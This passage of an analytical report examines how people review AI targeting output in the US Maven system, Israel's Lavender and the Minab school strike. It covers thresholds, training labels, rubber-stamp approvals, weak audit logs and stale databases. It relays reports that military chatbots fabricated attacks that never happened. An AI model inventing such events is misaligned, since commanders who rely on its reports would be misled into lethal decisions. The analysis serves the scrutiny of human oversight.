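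Chabrier-Montijo adds that new detections appear on the whole staff's maps as soon as an algorithm has processed the image, and that vetting starts then. An officer who glances at the map might therefore see boxes that nobody has checked. Chabrier-Montijo doesn't mention whether the display marks them as unchecked.

To nominate a target, the user right-clicks on the boxed vehicle and picks "Nominate to board" from a menu. Stanley described the whole action as "left click, right click, left click". The detection becomes a card on a target board, whose columns start with "deliberate" and "dynamic" and continue through weapon pairing, execution and damage assessment. Flecto's description includes no column for intelligence vetting or legal review. Users may still carry out those steps inside a column or in other software, and a ten-minute conference talk would naturally leave them out. According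 to Chabrier-Montijo, the system allowed staff in a January 2023 exercise to complete the approval process for sensitive targets within two hours.

In the demonstration, the target on the card is named "Computer Vision Detection", so a later reviewer could at least tell that software had made the identification. The descriptions don't show whether the card also includes the detector's score or the date of the picture.

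Next the software ranks the units that could carry out the attack. In a settings panel, the user can weight five criteria: fit with the commander's attack guidance, time to target, distance, fuel and munitions. In the demonstration, the top match was a Stryker armoured vehicle with a .50-calibre machine gun and 750 rounds, 4 minutes and 23 seconds from the target. The criteria do not include expected harm to civilians, so staff presumably estimate it elsewhere.

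This panel shows that designers can let users see and change a model's settings. Flecto describes nothing similar for the detector. There may be a good reason for the difference, since any commander can form a view on fuel and time, but choosing a detection threshold sensibly takes test data. Even so, the system could show users the threshold without letting them change it.

The user then orders the strike and watches the result on the sensor feeds. In practice, the order may leave Maven once it is given. *138th Field Artillery Brigade Incorporates Artificial Intelligence* (Lyddane, 2024) describes how Lyddane's brigade passes confirmed targets to the Army's separate artillery system, which generates the fire mission. Public accounts don't show how much of a target's history is passed on with the target.

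The last screen shows a damage assessment that reads "destroyed", "functionally destroyed" and "no collateral damage", each with the figure ">95%". The figure is presumably a confidence level, because a single strike can't be 95% free of collateral damage. Flecto doesn't explain who or what produced it, or from which images. It is the only measure of certainty in Flecto's account of the screens, and it appears after the weapon has hit.

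### What users may know beyond the demonstrations

Users may have access to facts that are missing from public material. For *Building the Tech Coalition*, Probasco (2024) interviewed members of the 18th Airborne Corps, the Army unit that did most to develop the system, and watched one of its exercises. She left out details of the software because forces were still using it, but she mentions that users can select which algorithms process their data. Those users must see at least a name for each algorithm, and perhaps a version number. She also notes that the interface and the data change with a user's role and clearance. An analyst may therefore have information about the detector that isn't on a commander's screen, and a conference audience would not see all of either screen.

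Some users also learn about the software from people. Lyddane's team of five in Qatar sat beside a Maven field representative and could ask questions about the program and say what to change. Probasco recounts that soldiers noticed an algorithm doing worse as the weather shifted, then worked with the developers to improve it. They seem to have found the problem by watching the output, and Probasco doesn't mention any warning on the screen.

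The war in Ukraine exposed a larger gap of the same kind, which Manson described in an interview on the Fresh Air episode *'Sueño Perro' pulls from the unused scraps of Iñárritu's groundbreaking film* (2026). When Russia invaded in 2022, US staff used Maven to look for Russian tanks in the snow, but its computer vision had learned from images of the Middle East and did not produce the detections they wanted. The display also lagged, often by eight seconds, because data crossed the Atlantic as many as four times, and some of it could be lost on the way.

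Staff could tell something was wrong because they knew columns of tanks were heading for Kyiv. In a less obvious case they might not have noticed, because a tank the system misses does not appear on the screen. Engineers gathered new images and retrained the algorithms overnight, so users who had learned how the old model behaved needed to know it had changed.

The one public figure on the training data comes from the Wikipedia entry *Project Maven*, which reports more than 4 million human-labelled images of military objects. The total doesn't show how many of those images include snow, and public sources don't establish whether users can find out.

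The Army's training material sets a modest standard. *Commander and Staff Guide to Data Literacy* (Hillner) says that staff who use Maven need a "cursory understanding" of how it works to appreciate its capabilities and limitations. On 10 March 2026, with the Iran war under way, *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training* (Stenson, 2026) reported that instructors had to develop a standard eight-hour course for operators. The official in charge of the training plan explained that the Army was fielding Maven so fast that training had to catch up. Eight hours could be enough to learn the menus and a detector's main weaknesses, but Stenson mentions only practical use, so the course may not cover weaknesses.

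An accident before Maven shows why that part of the training matters. Manson told Hendrix that US troops in Afghanistan in 2001 were calling in a strike when their targeting device's battery died. When the device came back on, it had replaced the enemy's coordinates with its own, and the missile hit the Americans.

### What language models add

Since late 2024, Maven has also included language models, chiefly Anthropic's Claude, which the Pentagon has moved to replace. Palantir documents reviewed by CSIS describe one tool for working with documents that users upload, another that provides interactive assistants, and a third for building new functions without writing code. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense (*'Insatiable appetite' for AI*) that the system can search vast libraries of intelligence reports and draft summaries or possible courses of action. Because users can build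 their own tools, a staff officer in the middle of a campaign may create a new assistant that no tester has examined.

Accounts differ on how close these models come to choosing targets. Manson told Fresh Air that Claude can assist with everything except sign-off, including matching weapons to targets, though she and Bateman both explain that language models don't find the targets in imagery. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* calls Claude an add-on that helps coordinate Maven's other parts and doesn't directly recommend targets. Klare (2026) goes further in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reporting that commanders can have the combined system list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by strategic importance.

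These descriptions may all be accurate. A model can pull every radar station out of a database and rank them without detecting any itself. A person still approves the targets, but the ranking affects which ones the commander considers first. A reviewer would want to know which database the model searched, what instructions it followed and what it left off the list.

GZERO Media (2026) reports that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before language models and 5,000 with them. CSIS cites an anonymous official who said targeting speed rose fivefold, on top of a tenfold increase from computer vision. Both reports rely on Manson, so they aren't independent. They also seem to describe capacity rather than strikes, since US forces hit about 13,000 targets in 38 days, or roughly 340 a day.

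The spokesperson told Breaking Defense that at one point in the Iran war, daily use of the models reached about 20 billion tokens, the chunks of text that a language model processes and generates. At three-quarters of a word per token, that is 15 billion words, which would take more than 80,000 people twelve hours to read at 250 words a minute. Such counts normally include the documents given to a model as well as its answers, and much of the use may have been unrelated to targets. But people can have read only a small part of that text, and they relied on the models to process the rest.

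When a detector draws a box around an object, the reviewer can see the object and judge it, but a written summary is shown in place of its evidence. Errors also add up when one answer draws on many detections. Palantir has demonstrated software agents that answer questions this way, using objects found by other programs.

Suppose an analyst asks what has changed in a valley, and the answer is that twelve launchers have moved north since Tuesday. If each detection has a 90% chance of being right and the errors are independent, the chance that all twelve are right is

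$$0.9^{12} \approx 0.28$$

The sentence reads like a plain fact, but it is probably wrong in at least one detail. Real errors tend to cluster, which can make the result better or worse. If the detector misread the same crane truck in photographs from several days, that truck might account for half of the supposed movement.

Officials at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and elsewhere told Manson that their chatbots run a quick series of checks before answering. If a commander asks whether to strike now, the software is supposed to challenge the question and test its own reply for a bias towards escalation. Manson has not seen these checks working. She told Fresh Air that people in the military had complained of chatbots fabricating attacks that never happened, and she told NPR (2026) that the safeguards need continual testing. From her description, users don't see the checks run,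 and it is unclear whether they can look up the results.

### How closely users check

Manson also told GZERO Media about an Army artillery targeter who was sceptical of the software at first but came round to it. He then found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets came up, though he could see little of why the software had flagged them.

This is one man's experience, retold by a reporter, and GZERO Media doesn't report how many of the detections were wrong. Fast clicking can be reasonable, because someone needs only about a second to recognise a tank in a sharp picture with a box around it. The story is worrying because the targeter described his own checking as a habit, and because he had been a sceptic. The clicks may also have served as training labels, as they do in Chabrier-Montijo's account. If so, some of the model's later training data would have come from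 a man who was accepting nearly everything.

Army leaders hope that units will be able to make 1,000 good decisions an hour, counting both the targets they choose and those they dismiss, Probasco reports. At that rate, a targeting cell of 20 people could spend 72 seconds on each decision if only one person handled it, and less if someone else checked it. The 18th Airborne Corps has practised for this in exercises called "1,000 Decisions an Hour", which stressed analysts by sending them thousands of detections.

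Cukor makes the best case on the other side. In an interview that CSIS quotes, he said that before this technology, analysts spent about 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. In a twelve-hour shift, 3 percent is about 22 minutes. If a fused display cut the gathering time by only a tenth, the time left for analysis would more than quadruple. A fused display also improves accuracy, because staff used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems, as Stanley described, and any transfer could introduce an error.

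Cukor's percentages sound like an experienced officer's impression rather than a measurement. The larger difficulty is that a command can use the time it saves to cut staff or handle more targets. According to Probasco, about 20 people in the 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of the most efficient targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000. If those 2,000 spent 3 percent of their time on analysis, as Cukor's figure implies, their analysis amounted to the full-time work of 60 people. A cell of 20 handling the same targets would have had at most a third as much time to analyse each one, even if gathering data took no time.

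This comparison is rough, because many of the 2,000 surely did other jobs and the newer result comes from exercises. But it suggests that the Army used much of the benefit to reduce staff. Even if Cukor is right that the software frees analysts to think, an analyst in a small cell may have less time for each target than before.

### What logs and user studies could settle

Much of this disagreement is about facts the military could measure. Manson told Hendrix that people took part at six points in the cycle leading to a strike, and that Maven was replacing them with computers at three of these and leaving them as supervisors at a fourth. To judge whether the faster decisions get enough vetting, she said, the public would need to know how long each one takes and how many sources people use to corroborate each target. Maven's supporters have told her that the system should make this easier,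 because every piece of data has a tag that an investigator can follow. The Department of War's answer about the 2024 strikes in Iraq casts some doubt on how well this works.

The simplest log would record how often analysts accept a detection, but an auditor would learn little from that rate alone. Suppose analysts accept 98 of every 100 detections. They may be doing excellent work if 98 of the 100 are military equipment, but if only 80 are, they have accepted at least 18 mistakes. The auditor therefore also needs to know what was there. This is often impossible to establish in war, but in exercises the Army places much of the equipment itself. The Army Research Laboratory and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency already capture results from the "1,000 Decisions" exercises to improve their models, and they could use similar records to study the analysts.

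Logs could also show whether users opened an older image for comparison or followed a summary back to the documents behind it. If almost nobody does, having the source one click away matters little. Comparing time sheets from before and after a unit adopted Maven would test Cukor's claim directly, if the time sheets recorded minutes of analysis per target as well as per shift.

A log can record that an analyst kept a picture on the screen for 90 seconds, but not whether the analyst was studying it. Testers could instead plant detections they know are false, as airport security services do with images of fictitious weapons, and count how many the analysts reject. If half of the analysts also saw the detector's score, the threshold and the age of the picture, the same test would show whether that information helped them catch the false detections.

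## What Israeli officers knew about Lavender's training and thresholds

Almost everything public about Lavender comes from officers who spoke anonymously, and the Israeli military disputes much of what they said. Israel has never shown the system to a conference audience, as the Pentagon has with Maven. The fullest account is Yuval Abraham's *Lavender* (2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language sister publication, Local Call. Abraham interviewed six intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war and worked directly with AI that generated targets. The Guardian ran a parallel report at the same time, but it drew on the same six people, so it is not independent confirmation.

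By their own account, some of the officers knew Lavender's approximate error rate and knew that its threshold changed, and one had worked with the team that trained it. The army still let officers approve the targets it nominated with very little checking, which suggests that disclosure alone may not improve review.

### From known militants to a list of 37,000

The officers said that in earlier wars the army used the term "human target" only for senior commanders. For each one, an officer had to cross-check the evidence of membership by hand, find the person's address and phone number, and work out when they were at home. Officers could do this for a few dozen people. After the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, the army extended the category to every member of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, whatever their rank. Israeli intelligence had not routinely tracked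 the junior members and often didn't know who they were.

Lavender was supposed to identify members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Its developers supplied data on known members, and the model learned which features they had in common. It then searched for those features in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents, and gave nearly everyone a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. People who scored above an adjustable threshold became potential targets. At its peak, the list of potential targets held about 37,000 people, or 1.6% of the population. About half of Gaza's residents are children, so if nearly everyone on the list was a man, it covered roughly one adult man in sixteen.

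The features Lavender used are not public. Abraham found examples of possible features in a 2021 book by a "Brigadier General Y.S.", whom he identified as the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. The examples include belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. The book doesn't name Lavender, so they may not match what the model used.

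A model trained on peacetime behaviour could go out of date in a war. Frequent moves might be a useful clue in peacetime, but the war soon displaced most of the population, and one officer said that people in Gaza were changing phones all the time. Unless its developers corrected for this, such a model could mistake flight from bombing for an attempt to hide. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from the London defence think tank RUSI, found no sign that anyone corrected Lavender while it was in use.

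Press coverage often confuses Lavender with two other programs. One of them, the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), proposes buildings and facilities, as The Conversation explains. Israel's targeting directorate collects drone footage, intercepted calls, surveillance data and open sources. The Gospel reportedly turns this material into locations for a brigade or division to attack, according to RUSI's *Israel's Targeting AI*. A reviewer can at least look at a picture of the building, though the picture may not show who uses it.

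"Where's Daddy?" only followed people who were already on a list, and alerted the military when they entered the family home. The officers said the army preferred to bomb them there, usually at night, because it was the easiest place to find them.

A strike on a suspected junior militant could therefore depend on three claims: that the man was a militant, that the phone the army was tracking was his, and that he was at home when the bomb fell. As the officers described it, the much-quoted 90 percent accuracy figure covers only the first claim. *NAZA* (Abraham and Szor, 2026), an article by the film-makers about their documentary of the same name, reports that in many cases the target turned out not to be at home.

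### What officers could open and what they had to open

Officers evidently had access to some of the underlying intelligence. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said he could quickly tell from a voice whether a target was a man, so he must have had access to audio. He also said that officers checked the machine's work more thoroughly at first and later stopped. The army had given them sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists and no longer required them to examine the raw intelligence or find out why the model had chosen someone.

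Before the war the procedure was slower, the officers told the Guardian, in a report relayed by Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza*. Several people would discuss an individual target, and a legal adviser would sign off. Displaying more of the data on screen would have done little to restore those checks, because the rules didn't require anyone to read it.

An officer who opened a man's file would not always have caught a mistake. The officers listed several known causes of false matches: a man might have the same name and nickname as a militant, use a phone that had once belonged to one, or be a militant's relative who spoke to him every day. In each case the officer would be reading the same misleading records that the model had used. An informant's report or an older file on the man might have cleared him, but Israel often had no older file on junior members.

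### Civil defence workers in the training data

The source who had worked with Lavender's data-science team told Abraham that the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely. Its training data included employees of the Hamas-run internal security ministry, among them civil defence workers, whom the source did not regard as militants. These workers put out fires and dig survivors from rubble, but because they worked for a government that Hamas controlled, they could be carelessly labelled as members of Hamas's armed wing.

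This endangers more people than the workers themselves. A model trained this way has a list of labelled people and a large population without labels, and it tends to give high scores to profiles that are more common on the list than in the population. For a profile $x$, let $m(x)$ be its frequency among real militants, $c(x)$ its frequency among civil defence workers and $g(x)$ its frequency in the whole population. If civil defence workers make up a share $q$ of the list, the score rises with

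$$\frac{(1-q)\,m(x) + q\,c(x)}{g(x)}$$

Some people work odd hours with a fixed crew, get a burst of calls after each explosion and travel straight to the site. Suppose this profile fits one in 1,000 people in the general population, one in 1,000 militants and 20 in 1,000 civil defence workers. If the training list contains only militants, the profile is as common on the list as in the general population, so it doesn't help the model identify militants. If a fifth of the people on the list are civil defence workers, the profile is 4.8 times as common there as in the general population, and the model treats it as a strong sign of militancy.

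These numbers are invented, but the effect doesn't depend on them. Ambulance drivers, journalists and electricity repair crews also hurry to explosions, so their scores would rise too, even if nobody had labelled any of them a militant. The source likewise warned that the decision brought many people with civilian patterns of communication into the pool of potential targets.

A reviewer could not have told from the nominations that the team had labelled civil defence workers as Hamas operatives, because a high score looks the same however the team chose its labels. An accuracy test might have missed this too. If the testers also counted these workers as operatives, they would have marked nominations of them as correct. The definition they used isn't public.

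Only one person has described the training data, and he gave no numbers. B.'s account offers some support for that description. He said that when the army at times defined an operative more broadly, the machine started to flag civil defence staff and police officers, who in his view helped the Hamas government but posed no real danger to soldiers. A loose label in the training data would produce that result, but so would a low threshold. No officer who approved targets is on record as having known at the time what the training data contained.

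### Who moved the threshold, and why

B. did know about the threshold. He said that on days when too few people scored high enough, officers attacked people with lower scores. He blamed constant pressure from above to supply more targets, and recalled that "they really shouted at us".

Some of that pressure may have started in the cabinet. In a commentary for +972, *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, Ben Daniel (2026) retells an exchange published in the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth. About 48 hours into the war, the chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, reported that the air force had struck 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it wasn't 5,000, and Halevi replied that the army didn't have 5,000 approved targets. By 10 November, the army said it had attacked 15,000. The exchange shows the pressure on officers who had few targets to offer, but not that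 anyone ordered a lower threshold. Many of the 15,000 were presumably buildings that Lavender had no part in choosing.

B. spoke of the threshold and the definition of an operative almost as if they were one setting. But a lower threshold only lengthens the list, while a broader definition, if it is used to label the training data, changes the ranking and could place a paramedic above a gunman. An investigator would need dated records of both.

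Nobody has said publicly who had the authority to change either setting, or whether anyone kept such a record. In a lecture at Tel Aviv University in 2023, the head of Unit 8200's AI centre described a similar tool and said that "we" rank the results and determine the threshold, according to footage that Abraham obtained. "We" could mean the developers, a committee or the officers on duty.

If the testimony is right, some related choices were informal. One officer recalled adding about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. He said that in retrospect this seemed like a serious decision, and that such decisions were not made at high levels.

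The officers don't describe checking more carefully when the threshold was lowered. It was lowered because there were too few targets, and longer checks would have brought the shortage back.

### The sample behind the 90 percent figure

According to the officers, about two weeks into the war intelligence staff checked by hand a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked. They concluded that the system had correctly identified affiliation with Hamas in about 90 percent of cases. Because of this result, the army approved sweeping use of Lavender, which had until then been an auxiliary tool.

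This was a reasonable method. With a sample of 400, chance would make the result differ from a check of the whole list by up to about three percentage points. But the checkers presumably relied on much of the same intelligence as Lavender, so they could have repeated its mistakes. "Affiliation with Hamas" may also be broader than membership of its military wing, and Abraham describes the figure in both ways. The result applied only to the threshold in force that week, and the officers don't mention a second check after the threshold changed.

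Abraham writes that officers who approved targets kept to their brief checks despite knowing that the system erred in about 10 percent of cases. One officer explained that the army treated mistakes statistically, so an officer who was unsure about a particular man could go ahead because the system was right often enough overall.

Knowing the error rate thus became a reason to check less. A single average can't show reviewers which cases are doubtful, although critics who want reviewers to have such figures expect them to be used that way. Error rates for people just above the threshold, or for men whose phone had recently changed hands, would have been more useful, but the officers mention no such breakdown. It is also unclear whether the commanders who authorised the strikes, their legal advisers or the pilots ever heard the 90 percent figure.

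Some of the officers defended this approach. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Another argued that a senior commander was worth an intelligence officer's time but a junior militant was not, and that in war one had to live with the errors. Grief and anger can distort judgement, as B. suggested, but the army has not published an error rate for targets that people identified by hand, so nobody outside can tell whether the machine did better. The army also did not have to choose between Lavender and a grieving soldier, since it could have sent Lavender's list to analysts with enough time to investigate each name.

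### The 20-second review

B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each target at this stage and got through dozens a day. He mainly confirmed that the person was male. The military wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad were thought to have no women, so a woman on the list had to be a mistake. He told the journalists that he added nothing as a human "apart from being a stamp of approval". If the target was a man, there was permission to bomb him, subject to an assessment of expected harm to civilians.

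This check is weak. Suppose 10 of every 100 people on the list are there by mistake, and two of those 10 are women. The check removes the two women and leaves eight mistakes among 98 people, so the share of correct identifications rises from 90% to just under 92%. According to B., most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a militant had given his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man. The check would catch none of these mistakes, because the person now using the phone is also male.

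At 20 seconds each, reviewing 37,000 people takes about 206 hours, or roughly one twelve-hour shift for 17 officers. If a proper check took two hours, which is only a guess, the same list would take 74,000 hours, or about a month of twelve-hour shifts for 200 analysts. RUSI puts the staff of Israel's targeting directorate in the hundreds. Fuller checks would have been slow and would have taken people from other work, but they don't look impossible. The officer who thought junior militants weren't worth the time was describing a choice about priorities.

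The 20-second figure is one officer's estimate of his own routine. Other officers may have taken longer, and practice probably varied between units and from month to month. Abraham's sources said that by the time he published, the army had stopped producing junior targets in bulk for strikes on homes, partly because of American pressure.

### What the military says

The Guardian published the military's main reply in full as *Israel Defence Forces' response to claims about use of 'Lavender' AI database* (2024). The military denied using AI to identify militants or to "predict whether a person is a terrorist". It described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. It also said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international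 law and in the military's own rules.

A few days later, the military's spokesman Nadav Shoshani defended the use of Lavender to collect and analyse information (UPI, 2024). Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) points out that the military doesn't appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. An explainer that the Israel Defense Forces (IDF, 2024) published that June and revised in October 2026 presents such tools as support for intelligence analysts.

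The military has since changed its wording slightly. In October 2026 it said that AI "has never independently selected targets to strike", according to Ben Kimon (2026), in *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at 'NAZA' film*. This claim is narrower than the one from 2024, because an army could use software to predict who is a militant and still truthfully say that the software never selected a target independently.

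### Where the accounts conflict

| What the officers said | What the military said | Can both be true? |
|---|---|---|
| Lavender scored people and marked up to 37,000. | Lavender is a database that cross-references intelligence. | Yes, if the database includes the scores. |
| The scores expressed how likely someone was to be a militant. | The military uses no system that tries to predict this. | No, unless the military means something unusual by "predict". |
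| Officers had no duty to examine the raw intelligence. | Directives require an independent examination of each target. | Only if wartime orders or habits departed from the directives. |
| An officer approved each target, often in seconds. | People make every decision to strike. | Yes. |

The accounts conflict most sharply over prediction. In his 2023 lecture, the head of Unit 8200's AI centre described a tool that finds dangerous people by their likeness to known militants, and said it had helped identify Hamas missile commanders in 2021. He stressed that people make the final decisions. He didn't name Lavender, and the army may have replaced the tool before the war. Even so, before the controversy he had described the kind of system that the military later denied using.

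The conflicting accounts of independent examination are harder to judge because the military mostly cites its directives, while the officers describe their working day. Armies break or relax their own rules under pressure, so officers may have spent only 20 seconds checking a target despite a strict directive, and publishing the directive would not show what they did. The six officers' accounts can't establish how the whole army handled thousands of targets. RUSI's analysis concludes that outsiders cannot fully judge the reported claims unless the military opens its systems to them.

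The military also argues that its critics rely on witnesses who saw only part of the targeting process. A military official told i24NEWS in September 2026 that targeting has seven stages, and that the people in the film *NAZA* all served in the first and had no access to the rest. If so, they may well be wrong about the final estimate of civilian deaths, or about precautions that planners added later.

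That answer is weaker on the question of who was a militant. In its October reply, the military said that only authorised intelligence officers identify targets, while other professionals plan the strikes and operational commanders decide on them. By that description, identification happens at the intelligence stage, where the military places the witnesses. Someone at a later stage could still catch a wrong identification by re-examining it. But in the American procedure, legal advisers and commanders usually work from the identification they receive, and B. mentioned only one check after his own, on civilian harm.

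### Testimony since 2024

Some later evidence comes from outside Abraham's circle of sources. In a Washington Post investigation from December 2024, republished by the NZ Herald, two people familiar with the work described a rule that lies between the two accounts. They said that a prediction from Lavender needed two pieces of human-derived intelligence to support it before the war, and that this fell to one at the start of the war. A soldier said that some poorly trained troops in the Gaza division attacked people without corroborating the predictions.

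This supports the military's claim that its rules required more than the software's output, and the officers' claim that the checks weakened. It also again describes Lavender as making predictions. An intelligence official told the Post that an officer must sign off on any recommendation, and the military said that the tools had made a human-led process more accurate and reduced harm to civilians. According to The Jerusalem Post's summary of the investigation, senior officers debated the quality of the intelligence that AI gathered and whether its recommendations received enough scrutiny.

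Human rights researchers and academics have mostly analysed the published accounts. Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that four digital tools Israel used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. In the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), the researchers Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak discuss an analysis that found that Lavender violates international humanitarian law. Such work can expose flaws in the reported design, but it provides no new testimony about how officers used the system.

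*NAZA*, a documentary by Abraham and Rachel Szor, adds witnesses. Named after the Hebrew military acronym for collateral damage, it draws on interviews with 24 soldiers, most of them intelligence officers. The film is not a fully independent check on the 2024 investigation, because Abraham worked on both, and he and Szor say they had already published some of the testimony in earlier articles.

The military's replies to the film are not fully consistent. On 11 September 2026 the IDF said that nobody could verify whether the interviewees had served in the military. Less than two weeks later, an IDF official told i24NEWS which stage of the process they had worked in. By October the military said only that the interviewees "usually" described the early stages.

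Some of the military's complaints about the film are fair, however. It objects in i24NEWS's *The tragic consequences of war do not justify distorting the facts* (2026) that the film gives no dates, places or casualty figures for the strikes it describes, which makes them impossible to investigate. The military also says that the film-makers didn't ask it to respond to the allegations before the premiere or give it a copy of the film afterwards.

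The Guardian, which produced the film, answered in December that some interviewees had taken part in several stages, including final approval. It said it had checked their testimony against leaked classified documents, investigations of individual strikes and other confidential sources, according to i24NEWS's *IDF disputes allegations in documentary NAZA as it becomes available to watch* (2026). The documents could settle several of these points if they include the sample check or a log of threshold changes, but the public has only the newspaper's description of them.

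The military has better evidence than either side has published. It says its assessments of past strikes have led it to review hundreds of incidents, and those reviews might show how often it killed the person it meant to kill. It has also not disclosed how often officers overrode the AI tools' recommendations. If Lavender was wrong about one name in ten, analysts who examined each name independently should have rejected a good many, while officers who checked only whether the target was a man would have rejected very few.

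## The Minab school strike and out-of-date target data

Officers who reviewed Lavender's lists had to decide whether a stranger belonged to an armed group. A much easier question was whether one targeted building in Minab, a town in southern Iran, was still part of a naval base. The building had become an elementary school years earlier, but American target data still listed it as military. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that a missile strike hit the school at around 10:45 a.m. on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran.

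The United States has not formally accepted responsibility, but The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that the military's own preliminary inquiry blamed an American Tomahawk cruise missile and a targeting mistake. The Pentagon opened a formal investigation, known as a 15-6, into how the mistake happened, according to NPR (2026). An Air Force general from outside Central Command, which was running the war, submitted the findings in April. In May the head of Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, said the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). The Pentagon still hadn't published the findings in late October. Most of what is known about the decisions therefore comes from anonymous sources, while satellite images provide firmer evidence about the site.

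Counts of the dead differ. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 teachers, according to CNN's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, and Iranian officials gave the Times a total of at least 175. A UN fact-finding mission later reported 157 dead, including 123 children, and a separate UN communication in July cited information that at least 168 people had died. Both UN figures appear in EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The highest total, nearly 200 people including 120 children, comes from an article by Bloomberg's Katrina Manson, published in Russian translation as The Wall Street Journal's *Обо всем знали* (2026). One report gives 168 as the number of children killed and another gives it as the total number of dead, so somebody may have confused the two.

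### A school listed as part of a naval base

The listing was once correct. Satellite images from 2013 show the building and an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) base in one compound. By 2016 a fence separated them and the building had its own entrance. The Times also found that the watchtowers beside the building were gone and that it had gained three public entrances, a painted sports field, and blue and pink walls. Images from December 2025 show dozens of children playing in the yard, according to Harici's *Senior US military officers ignored system alerts on obsolete targets* (2026), a summary of CNN's reporting. The school's exact opening date is unclear.

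The school was easy to find. Just Security noted its "years-long online presence", and Albergotti reports that Reuters found it in Iranian business listings. An Associated Press analysis carried by KTNV found features visible from the air that could have identified the school as civilian. It found such features at other sites hit that day too, so the school's record may not have been the only bad one on the target list.

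According to Manson's sources, an intelligence analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital tool. The tool was not connected to the official target database, and the note never reached commanders. Reviewers checked the site several more times in the following years without correcting the database.

| Date | At the site | In American records |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | The building and the base share a compound | Military, which appears to be correct |
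| 2016 | A fence separates them, and the building has its own entrance | Still military |
| 2019 | The building is a school | An analyst notes the change in a separate tool, and the target database stays as it was |
| 2019 to early 2026 | Children use the yard | Reviewers recheck the site and leave the entry unchanged |
| Weeks before the war | No reported change | Alerts warn that intelligence on Iranian targets is old |
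| 28 February 2026 | School is in session | The building is on the strike list as military |

Old pictures don't fully explain the mistake. Manson relays an earlier New York Times report that targeting staff used seven-year-old imagery. That would date it to about 2019, three years after the fence went up, so it probably showed the fence and the separate entrance. If so, the staff had evidence of the change, along with a label that was older than the imagery. A reviewer who sees only the date of the image could easily miss that the label dates from before 2016.

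*27 Years Later, Still Bombing the Wrong Targets* (2026), an essay by a former US intelligence officer, suggests how a label can last so long. The writer assumes that the whole compound had a single number in the target database, with several aim points, one of them on what later became the school. The essay is openly speculative, but if the assumption is right, a reviewer who asked whether the compound was still an IRGC base would have correctly answered yes, and would have had to ask the same question about each building to find the mistake.

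### MIDB, MARS and the unconnected tools

The official database, the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), dates from the 1980s and depends on people typing in changes by hand. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) oversees it and supplies target data to commands such as Central Command. People briefed on the inquiry told the Times that the agency's "target coding" marked the school building as a military target. Officers at Central Command then used the data to create the strike coordinates.

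The planned replacement, the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System (MARS), is supposed to use machine learning and automate more of the updating, but the move to it is years behind schedule. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had pointed out long-standing deficiencies by 2020. Both databases existed when the war began, but official targeting still relied on the older one.

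Manson reported that at least two other databases in which analysts record what they see in imagery have never been linked to MIDB. There is some reason to keep comments apart from the official record, because if any analyst could change an entry, a mistaken comment might remove a real missile site or list a warehouse as a barracks. But the official entry could at least display the comment, so that the next reviewer knew a colleague had doubts. In the Times' earlier account, which Manson cites, the analyst told one other person that the building looked like a school. The correction then depended on someone with access to MIDB hearing about it and making the change.

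In a July letter to the Pentagon, Senator Tim Kaine (2026) asked what formal procedure analysts have for reporting a concern about a target and what review should follow. No answer is public. If no procedure existed, the analyst may have done everything the job required.

Out-of-date target data was a familiar problem. A former senior intelligence official told Manson that in the mid-2010s some data for places such as Syria, where the United States had little combat experience, was 10 to 20 years old. Some staff worked double shifts and weekends to update it by hand. From 2017 the intelligence agencies also updated data on several thousand targets in North Korea, using new satellite images. Updating the most important information took more than a year. A command that starts updating data on thousands of Iranian targets a few weeks before a war is therefore unlikely to finish in time. The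 DIA had also given Iran's navy less attention than its missiles, according to the Times.

The Pentagon's unpublished targeting doctrine of April 2026, which Bloomberg saw, requires the whole targeting system to use shared, standardised intelligence and stop relying on local databases. It also says there is not yet a single agreed way to do this.

### Repeated reviews and optional vetting

Kaine wrote that reviewers kept revalidating the school as a legitimate military target after 2019. Several reviews sound safer than one, but that depends on how independent they are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of five reviewers has a 40% chance of noticing the change. If they work independently, the chance that all five miss it is

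$$0.6^5 \approx 0.08$$

If each reviewer starts from the previous reviewer's conclusion and looks at the same picture, five reviews may be little better than one, and the chance of missing the school stays close to 60%. The former intelligence officer thinks something like this happened. An analyst who has looked at hundreds of targets finds it easier to leave an entry alone than to argue for changing it.

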